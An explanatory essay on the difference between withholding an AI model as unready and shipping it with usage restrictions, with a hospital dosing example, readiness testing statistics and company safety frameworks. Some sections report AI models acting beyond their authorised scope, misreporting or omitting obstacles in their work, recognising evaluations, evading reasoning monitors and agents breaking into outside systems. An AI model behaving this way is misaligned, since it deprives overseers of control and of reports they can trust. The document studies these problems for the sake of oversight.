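# Withholding an AI system as unready versus shipping it with usage restrictions

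## What is the difference between withholding an AI system and restricting its use?

A company can keep its AI system out of a given use in two ways. It can withhold the system, either from everyone or from a particular customer, or it can deliver the system with a usage restriction, which limits what the customer may do with it. The choice comes up most often with large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as Claude, because one model can attempt many different tasks. It became a public question in 2026, when Anthropic, which builds Claude, refused to let the US Department of Defense use the model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the resulting litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, as ongoing in November 2026.

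The developer is the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, a bank or a ministry. Deployers often get access through other companies. The Pentagon, for example, got access to Claude through partner platforms and defence contractors, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Governments have used training computation as a rough proxy for this. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite the European Union's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a US executive order, since revoked, that set its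 reporting threshold at 10^26.

Toh and Jain complain that most debate about releasing AI systems treats two decisions as one: how capable a system may become, and who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. Usage restrictions are among those terms, so a customer may be entitled to a model but barred from one use of it.

### Ready for what, and where?

A readiness judgement is a finding that a system is, or is not, safe and reliable enough for a stated use. Suppose a hospital wants a frontier model. The developer has tested the model on summarising clinical notes and offers it for that work, but nobody has validated it for setting drug doses. The contract also bars the hospital from using it to deny patients care on grounds of cost. If the hospital's director asks whether the model is "ready for medicine", the developer cannot sensibly answer yes or no, because readiness depends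 on which use the director means.

A doctor who reads a summary also has the notes and may catch an omission, but a wrong dose may reach the patient before anyone notices. "Setting doses" also covers several uses. For example, the model might propose a dose to a pharmacist who checks it, or it might send the dose straight to an infusion pump.

Anthropic draws lines of this kind in its usage policy, which sets out permitted and forbidden uses. Customers accept the policy by contract, and members of the public accept it through Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). The version that took effect on 12 November 2026 (the date given in Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*) exempts internal summarising from the special requirements for high-risk uses. If the model recommends a dose, a qualified person with authority to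 change the output must review it before it reaches the patient, and the patient must be told that AI produced it. If hardware acts on the model's output and adjusts a drug without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment or a separate controller must enforce the dose limits independently of the model. The model may be the same in all three cases, but the requirements are stricter when an error could do more harm or is less likely to be caught.

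Toh and Jain argue more generally that the same capability has different worst outcomes in different domains, and that two equally capable systems pose different risks if one acts more on its own. They propose a five-level scale of autonomy, from a system that only responds to direct prompts (level 0) to one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment (level 4). The pharmacist's assistant would rank near the bottom. A model left to run an infusion pump overnight would probably reach level 3, where a system operates for long periods with delegated authority over external actions.

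A finding that a model is ready also applies only to the version tested. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own and that Anthropic must train a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. A new version can fail a test that the old one passed, or pass one that it failed, so a hospital that validated the spring model for note summaries has learned something about the autumn model but has not validated it.

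### Three arrangements

Suppose that in early tests the model's summaries leave out patients' allergies, and the developer declines to supply the hospital at all. The developer is then withholding the model, and the hospital has no usage rules to follow because it has no model to use. A developer can also withhold a model from some customers and not others. Under limited access, it releases the model, or some of its capabilities, only to selected and vetted users. Anthropic did roughly this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model it deployed for defensive cyber security work.

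Now suppose the developer fixes the omissions and delivers the model. The developer prohibits using it for dosing, because the model would do that badly or because nobody knows how well it would do it. The developer also does not want its product used to deny care on grounds of cost, so it prohibits that too, even though a model that reads notes well could probably, given a price list, rank treatments by cost and expected benefit about as competently as the hospital's own analysts.

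The contract could state both exclusions in one sentence: "The customer shall not use the model to set medication doses or to deny care on grounds of cost." The hospital's lawyers would learn from it that the two uses are prohibited, but not why. Doctors and managers must comply with both prohibitions equally, and the developer can suspend the hospital's access on the same terms if anyone violates either one.

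Real policies also often group uses together without distinguishing why each is restricted. Anthropic lists advice on doses and the denial of treatment together as high-risk recommendations and requires human review for both, a milder restriction than the ban in the hypothetical contract. It lists outright bans separately. Under the general policy, a qualified official may use Claude to help determine an asylum claim, subject to review and disclosure, but nobody may use it to suggest whom the police should arrest. Anthropic attaches no separate reason to either rule, so a reader cannot tell whether the company thinks Claude is worse at criminal justice than at asylum law, finds one use less acceptable, or both.

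Developers can deal with unreadiness by restricting a model's use as well as by withholding it, so a usage policy can reflect judgements about readiness as well as morality. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a description of Anthropic's policy as covering "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". On that description, the policy identifies uses the model isn't ready for, and customers promise to avoid them. The phrase covers two situations. A developer may never have built or tested its model for a use such as drug dosing, or it may have tried and found the results inadequate. The developer has evidence that the model fails only in the second case.

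Either kind of exclusion can work without giving the developer a say in individual cases. A ban on using a system for drug dosing, for example, rules out that use in advance without requiring the developer to approve each prescription. In March 2026, Anthropic said its military exclusions worked this way, describing them as concerning "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The Pentagon took a different view of what Anthropic had asked for.

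A court may disregard the developer's reason. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. According to the Associated Press article *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A buyer who needs the excluded use today can reasonably take the same view, but one who wants to know whether the use will be allowed next year, and what would help bring that about, has to ask for the reason.

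### Three reasons, and the evidence that would end each

A developer may exclude a use because the model is unreliable at it, meaning that it does the task badly or nobody has shown that it does it well. Evidence that the model meets a stated standard for that use, in the stated setting, removes the reason for the exclusion. A hospital, for example, could run the model on past prescriptions, so that no patient receives its doses, and have pharmacists count its errors and grade their severity. Changing the setting can also remove the reason, since a model too unreliable to control a drug pump may be good enough to draft a dose that a pharmacist checks.

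In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a reason of this type for excluding fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human decision once activated. He wrote that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability. Someone who gives this reason appears to accept that the exclusion could end.

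A developer may restrict a task that the model does well because some people could misuse the answers. For example, a hospital's poisons unit may want to know which toxins escape routine blood screening, but a poisoner would want to know too. The developer has therefore trained the model to refuse such questions. This refusal is a safeguard, a technical measure that makes a forbidden use harder. Better test results are not a reason to lift the restriction and may strengthen the case for it, since a more accurate answer would be more useful to a poisoner. The relevant evidence is whether the developer can verify that the person asking is a toxicologist, and whether it can detect and stop abuse if that verification fails.

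Anthropic runs two programs on this principle, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which users can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Its rules allow testers to look for vulnerabilities in a system only with the owner's permission. Anthropic has also relaxed a limit to suit a particular customer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners to enable use suited to the agency's "mission and expertise", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

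How far a developer can rely on evidence about controls depends on who holds the model. According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts a model itself can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, the developer can do none of these things to that copy. A developer might therefore let the poisons unit use the model for a sensitive purpose through a hosted service but refuse to give the hospital a copy for the same purpose.

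A developer that objects to a use in principle believes that nobody should use its system for that task, however well the system performs. If it objects to denying patients care because of cost, a study showing that the model ranks patients by cost more accurately than the hospital's analysts would not answer the objection. If anything, a more efficient system would be worse from the developer's point of view. The developer could lift the exclusion because an argument persuaded it, because its leadership simply changed its mind, or because the institutions around the use changed. For example, a legislature might set public criteria for rationing care, with a right of appeal, and the developer might then conclude that the decision rested with a legitimate authority.

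Amodei placed mass domestic surveillance under this heading, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". He added that where such surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. But new legislation might not lead Anthropic to allow this use. If Congress prohibited the practice, Anthropic's exclusion would become redundant but stay in place. If Congress instead authorised it under judicial warrants, Anthropic would have to decide whether it had objected to the surveillance itself or to the lack of legal control, and data on the system's accuracy would not help it decide.

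In practice, unreliability and principle are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because any standard of reliability reflects a view about which errors matter. Anthropic waives human review when a model approves coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, but requires it when the model refuses coverage or approves only part. The model may read the same file and apply the same criteria in both cases, so its accuracy alone can hardly explain the difference. The rule differs because a wrong refusal deprives the patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. Treating those errors differently is a defensible moral choice, and people have to make such choices to set a standard before tests can show whether a model meets it.

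The table compares the three arrangements, using the hospital as the example.

| | The developer does not deliver the system | The developer delivers it and excludes a use that it would do badly | The developer delivers it and excludes a use that it could do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital example | Summaries omit allergies, so the hospital gets no model | No setting of drug doses | No denial of care on grounds of cost |
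| Who holds the system | The developer alone | The developer as host, or the hospital or a contractor with its own copy | The same |
| Who makes the decision | The developer | The developer judges readiness; the hospital accepts the limit by contract and decides everything inside it | The developer chooses the limit; the hospital accepts it by contract and decides everything inside it |
| Who must comply | Nobody outside the developer | The hospital and its staff | The hospital and its staff |
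| What would change the answer | A better model, or better evidence about this one | Test results that meet a standard for dosing, or a setting with more human checking | For misuse: vetted users and safeguards that hold. For an objection in principle: a persuasive argument or a change in law or institutions |

The table presents withholding as a response to unreadiness, which is the simplest case. A developer may also withhold a model so capable that it fears misuse, or refuse a customer on principle. In those cases, the evidence that would change the developer's decision depends on the reason for it, as with an exclusion in a contract.

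### Where the distinction is hard to apply

A developer that objects to denying care because of cost can avoid saying so by telling the hospital, truthfully, that nobody has validated the model for coverage decisions. This doesn't accuse the customer of anything, but the hospital may offer to pay for a validation study. If the developer agrees, and lifts the exclusion when the model passes, the exclusion was about readiness. If it declines the study, or finds a new defect after every success, the hospital may reasonably infer that it objects in principle. Asking the developer at the outset whether it would allow the use if the model did it perfectly can help distinguish the two.

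Anthropic's reasons for restricting surveillance can be hard to sort this way. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei called both excluded uses unsafe, based on Claude's training and testing. His concern about surveillance was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a claim about reliability. He wrote in January 2026 that the company's proposals arose from its understanding of how its models behave and did not second-guess the military's expertise. Yet the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also cites Anthropic's position that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". In public, the company has given a separate reason for each limit. The Straits Times, in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic called AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons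 and opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights.

None of this proves that the reliability argument about surveillance was a pretext, since an exclusion can rest on two reasons at once and last until both are resolved. But in his public statement, Amodei offers joint research to make autonomous weapons more reliable and makes no such offer for surveillance. If the company's real concern had been over-collection, it could have proposed research on that too. The better reading is that the reliability argument about surveillance was sincere but secondary, and that the company would still have refused this use even if the model collected exactly what its user intended.

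Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a developer's concern is about what a system can do or how it is being used. An Anthropic executive once raised a question with a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and the Pentagon later cited the incident against the company. The court noted that the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, doubted the task's morality or legality, or had some other concern.

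If the developer presents a moral objection as a doubt about readiness, the hospital may pay for a study that was never going to matter. The developer has also based its refusal on a fact that may change. If the model passes, the developer must either give way or make the moral argument late, when it will look like a pretext.

A developer can also sincerely judge a system unready without naming a standard it could meet. "Not ready for dosing" might mean that the model must make fewer serious errors than the hospital's pharmacists on an agreed set of prescriptions, or it might mean only that the developer is uneasy. Amodei gave no error rate, test or point of comparison for autonomous weapons. He also said that such weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", but did not list them. Even if the model improved greatly, it would therefore remain unclear whether the exclusion should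 end.

A developer may have fair reasons not to set a passing score. It may not yet know which measurements predict safe behaviour in the field, and a threshold set too early may be too low or may encourage developers to train for the test. Part of the standard for weapons is arguably the military's to set, and part of the standard for drug doses is up to clinicians and regulators. These reasons do not excuse the lack of a procedure, because long before a developer knows what score would be enough, it can say who would run the tests, what kinds of cases they would cover, and when it will reconsider the question. A hospital that is told "not ready" without any of these details should plan as though the exclusion were permanent.

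## How does a developer judge that a system is not ready for a use?

To tell the hospital more than "not ready", a developer needs to define the use and the setting, list the ways the system could fail and the harm each would cause, and set a failure rate it could tolerate. It then needs to test the system, allow for differences between the tests and real use, decide whether the system is ready, and state what would reopen that decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out similar elements, drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

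### Setting the standard before the test

The developer might start with a narrow use in which the model proposes doses of common antibiotics for adult inpatients and a pharmacist checks each proposal before a nurse gives the drug. This use excludes children, chemotherapy and infusion pumps, so even a perfect result would provide no evidence about them.

Clinicians can then help the developer list the possible failures, such as a misplaced decimal point, a missed allergy, or a normal dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. A less severe error may be more dangerous if it is harder to notice. A pharmacist will probably notice a tenfold overdose but may miss a normal dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys, because it looks ordinary on the screen.

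The tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do and how likely someone is to catch it first. Suppose the hospital writes 200,000 of these prescriptions a year, and its clinicians decide that no more than two serious errors a year may reach patients. If pharmacists catch nine in ten serious errors, the model may make 20 a year, or one in 10,000 prescriptions. Without the pharmacists, it could make only two a year, or one in 100,000.

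Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer should state its risk tolerance openly, as a probability and a severity of harm. Otherwise its choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts, and outsiders have no stated figure to criticise. All twelve AI companies they assessed scored below 25% on this point. The companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition.

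### Why capability is not reliability

A model that can do a task once may still fail at it often. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures how reliably AI agents complete tasks of different lengths. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI agent six times on each. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty in human working time, not how long the model can run on its own.

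On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon was just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondhand report citing the commentator Ethan Mollick. A user who accepts success half the time could therefore give the model tasks that take an expert two days, while one who wants success four times in five should keep to tasks that take an expert about three hours.

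A system that succeeds four times in five is still useless for drug doses. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. METR's curve allows a rough estimate, since it is a straight line when the log-odds of success are plotted against the logarithm of task length. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about 4.60 at 99%. Moving from 50% to 80% shortens the task from 16 hours to three, a factor of 5.3. Moving from 50% to 99% would shorten it by 5.3 to the power of 4.60/1.39, a factor of roughly 250, which leaves a task of about four minutes. Nobody has measured this figure and the curve may not hold that far out, but the estimate gives some idea of how quickly the manageable task shrinks as the user asks for more reliability.

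The published figures are uncertain too. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the true value behind "at least 16 hours" could be much higher. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task suite in January, the new estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error. A harder problem for a hospital is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, and it expects horizons to differ greatly between fields.

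### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the developer runs the dosing assistant on *n* past prescriptions and pharmacists find no serious error. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

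If the model handles 300 prescriptions without a failure, the developer can thus claim only that it fails less than once in 100. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If a pharmacist spends two minutes checking each, that takes 1,000 hours. The version without a pharmacist has a standard of one in 100,000, so it would need 300,000 trials. A full METR evaluation consists of roughly 1,000 runs. Even if every run were independent and free of failures, the evaluation could not rule out a failure rate of 0.3%.

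One serious error raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to about 47,000. Even a model with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 prescriptions, a tenth of what the standard allows, would make at least one such error in 30,000 trials about a quarter of the time. The developer should therefore decide beforehand what it will do after a failure. If it simply repeats the test until it gets a run without a serious error, the 95% figure no longer holds.

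Independent trials are also harder to get than numerous ones. METR looked at how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 handled tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When failures cluster like this, repeating the same task adds little information. A developer that generates 30,000 prescriptions by varying 300 standard cases may have closer to 300 independent trials.

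### Why a clean result may not carry over

The 3/*n* bound applies to cases drawn from the same population as the test cases, but an adversary chooses cases to cause errors. A patient who wants opioids might alter a referral letter until the model proposes a high dose, then reuse the wording that worked. That patient can then repeatedly trigger an error that random testing would find once in a million cases. Attack tests can find some of these weaknesses, but developers can't calculate a failure rate from the number of failed attacks, because the next attacker may try something else.

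Conditions also change after the test. The hospital may buy a drug in a new strength or replace its records software. Months of good proposals may also make the pharmacists less careful. If they catch eight in ten serious errors instead of nine, twice as many reach patients, even though the model is no worse.

Models that recognise tests are a more basic problem. If a model is more careful when it detects an evaluation, all 30,000 trials come from a situation that no patient will ever be in, and another 30,000 would not help. According to OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The blogger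 concludes that similar scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended, now indicate a decline. That may be too strong, since better detection of awareness would also produce more reported signs of it, but the scores do deserve less weight than before.

One partial remedy is to test on material that resembles real use as closely as possible. The hospital could run the model on live prescriptions for some months while hiding its proposals from staff. In a related approach, OpenAI simulated deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool, to forecast misbehaviour (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The developer can also set a stricter standard than it needs, to allow for problems the tests missed.

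### Deciding, and saying what would reopen the decision

Besides answering yes or no, the developer can now exclude dosing, allow it only for some drugs, require a second check, or start with one ward. It needs to write down the reasons for its choice. In safety-critical industries, engineers do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the dosing assistant would open with the claim that no more than two serious errors a year will reach patients, then break it into parts: the model's error rate, the pharmacists' catch rate, and the similarity between test cases and real patients. The developer would attach evidence to each part and list its assumptions.

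Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments common in safety cases for frontier models: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it has one, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. The first helps a developer show that a model could not assist a poisoner, but not that it can handle dosing well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as release to certain users or application to certain tasks, so a developer could make a separate argument for each.

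The hospital can also use the assumptions in a safety case to decide when to reopen the decision. If the developer assumed that pharmacists catch nine errors in ten, an audit showing that they catch eight in ten should trigger a review. If the developer refused the use because the model missed kidney disease, a new version that passes those cases should also trigger one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a similar commitment for approvals. The company documents why it accepts a model's risks and which foreseeable conditions may invalidate that justification, and it decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

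In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its own work after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it gave conditions for resuming. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many workloads involving the then unreleased Astra model would stay paused until staff had moved them to upgraded, more secure environments, which an engineer can verify. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for desired results, until it had "more evidence of alignment". It did not say how much evidence it would need, so this condition is closer to a promise to reconsider the decision later.

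### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release. These frameworks would not settle the hospital's question. OpenAI's, for example, covers severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so it does not apply to occasional wrong doses. The hospital also wants to know whether a model is capable enough to be trusted, and the frameworks are largely meant for identifying dangerous capabilities.

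OpenAI has two such documents. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from 2023, sets capability thresholds for severe risks. The governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May applies parts of the *Preparedness Framework* to meet laws in California and the European Union, and sorts models into tiers. At the top tier for cyber attacks, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures reduce it. The company decides what is acceptable by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. For manipulation of the public, it relies more on monitoring after release than on tests before release.

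The framework lets OpenAI treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule this out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, restricting work on the model before reaching a final classification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This approach reverses the usual burden of proof, since missing evidence counts against release.

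At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. It is less clear who does the underlying work. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight, but the company's practice has since gone further. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes alignment tests and close monitoring for models that only staff use.

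Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published roadmaps of planned safety work and on reports about the risks of its models. Under the earlier version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. Anthropic says its risk management begins in training and covers internal use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

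The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" in fields such as cyber attack and biological weapons. Once a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before any external launch, and the launch can go ahead only if a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use.

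The loss of Anthropic's pledge matters because pausing used to be a shared commitment. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three companies' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Under Anthropic's current policy, a finding that safeguards are inadequate no longer determines the company's response, which also depends on its rivals. OpenAI has a milder clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against competitors could weaken their standards together.

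An assessment published in December 2025 scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. It predates both Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework, so the scores do not describe the current texts. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among its peers would have scored 54%. Phrases such as "may consider" were common in the passages on pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail something like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores reflect what companies wrote down, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. Vague promises are still a defect, because nobody can check whether a company has kept them.

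### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI took the unusual step of announcing that it had shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not ready. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October, for complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

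The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used outside tools where this could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before the job is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* quotes Jain as saying that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Training that improves one may worsen the other, so a new version can be better on average and still be less ready.

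A usage restriction would have done little about these defects, because it governs what customers ask for, and GPT-6.1 Astra did things its users had not asked for and then sometimes misreported them. OpenAI could perhaps have released the model without access to outside tools, which would have solved part of the problem but defeated much of the product's purpose.

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name the evaluations, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes. The coverage gives no scores or passing marks, and it attributes the decision to OpenAI without naming a person or committee responsible. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for later GPT-6 models while it investigated the problem, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. Reporters wrote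 that the company had scrapped or cancelled the model, but OpenAI's November document described a postponement that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria, Exame reports.

The missing scores became more important on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The system card, as quoted by thezvi, says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The newer model's lapses may have been milder or rarer, or OpenAI may have judged that other improvements outweighed them. Without comparable figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard for release.

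On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal that would make such decisions easier to follow. The proposal argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

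*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case, and a newly found flaw that could invalidate it triggers a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI said it was putting these practices in place internally.

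The public record of the GPT-6.1 decision contains no comparable written argument, dissent or named holder of a veto. But the proposal would not have required them. It covers only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of a model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In it, OpenAI promises to publish findings after serious misalignment incidents, but not the safety cases themselves. OpenAI would do well to extend the dissenting report and the individual vetoes to releases, which affect customers most directly.

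### Who checks the developer?

In all these cases the developer writes the standard, runs the tests and judges the results. It has a motive to call a product ready, since it earns money only from what it sells. It may also have reasons to call a ready product unready, such as hiding a disappointing model, keeping a strong one for its own research, or avoiding a customer whose politics it dislikes.

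Both suspicions can be raised about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved it in the week of a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents, after months of bad publicity about its own rogue agents, so the announcement was politically convenient. It also came a day before the company's developer conference, an awkward time to lose a product. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The commercial cost makes a purely cosmetic decision less likely, but it does not show that the model failed a sound test.

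Formal duties offer some protection. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. But a director's motives are hard to prove, and a vague framework is hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues also note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

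Outside testing is the better reply, because a second tester can find what the first one missed or did not want to find. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, both evaluated GPT-6 Astra, and its system card includes their work. Under OpenAI's governance framework, however, the company only "may" seek input from outside experts, so it can choose when to do so.

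Outside testers also have limited time. A METR time horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. At its last update, in May 2026, the page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR's testers face the same limits as the developer's own staff, and a model that recognises an internal test may also recognise an external one.

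Outside testing is also better at exposing false claims of readiness than false claims of unreadiness. Once a developer sells a model, customers and researchers can test it and publish what they find, but only people the developer admits can test a withheld model. METR commits to publishing a time horizon it can stand behind once a model is public, but that commitment does not cover a model that never becomes public. Likewise, if the developer declines to supply the hospital at all, the hospital cannot run 30,000 prescriptions through the model. It can ask the developer to let an independent laboratory run them, under an agreement that the laboratory will publish the result whatever it is.

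## How are usage restrictions enforced, and where do they fail?

Once the hospital has the model, several thousand employees have to follow the ban on using it for dosing or to deny care because of cost, and most of them will never read the contract. The developer can rely on the contract alone, or it can also train the model to refuse banned uses, run filters and monitoring alongside it, vet customers, and withdraw access. Its options depend largely on who runs the computers that host the model.

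### Contract terms

The developer writes the contract terms, and the customer's own managers apply them. The developer learns of a breach only from its logs, if it has any, or from somebody who reports it, such as an employee, a patient or a journalist.

Contracts can prohibit uses that software can't distinguish from legitimate ones. A hospital manager might ask the model to rank treatments by cost and benefit for an ordinary spending audit or for a plan to refuse care. The request could be identical in both cases, and only the contract addresses what the manager does with the answer. Contracts also create legal work for legitimate users, and staff who are unsure what the terms allow may avoid permitted uses. The terms fail when a breach stays secret, or when the wording is vague enough for the customer to argue that no breach occurred.

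### Refusals trained into the model

Refusals trained into a model are part of every copy and work without a connection to the developer. However, the model can judge a request only by what it can read. It can recognise a question about undetectable toxins but cannot check who is asking, so it may answer a poisoner who lies convincingly and refuse a toxicologist who asks bluntly.

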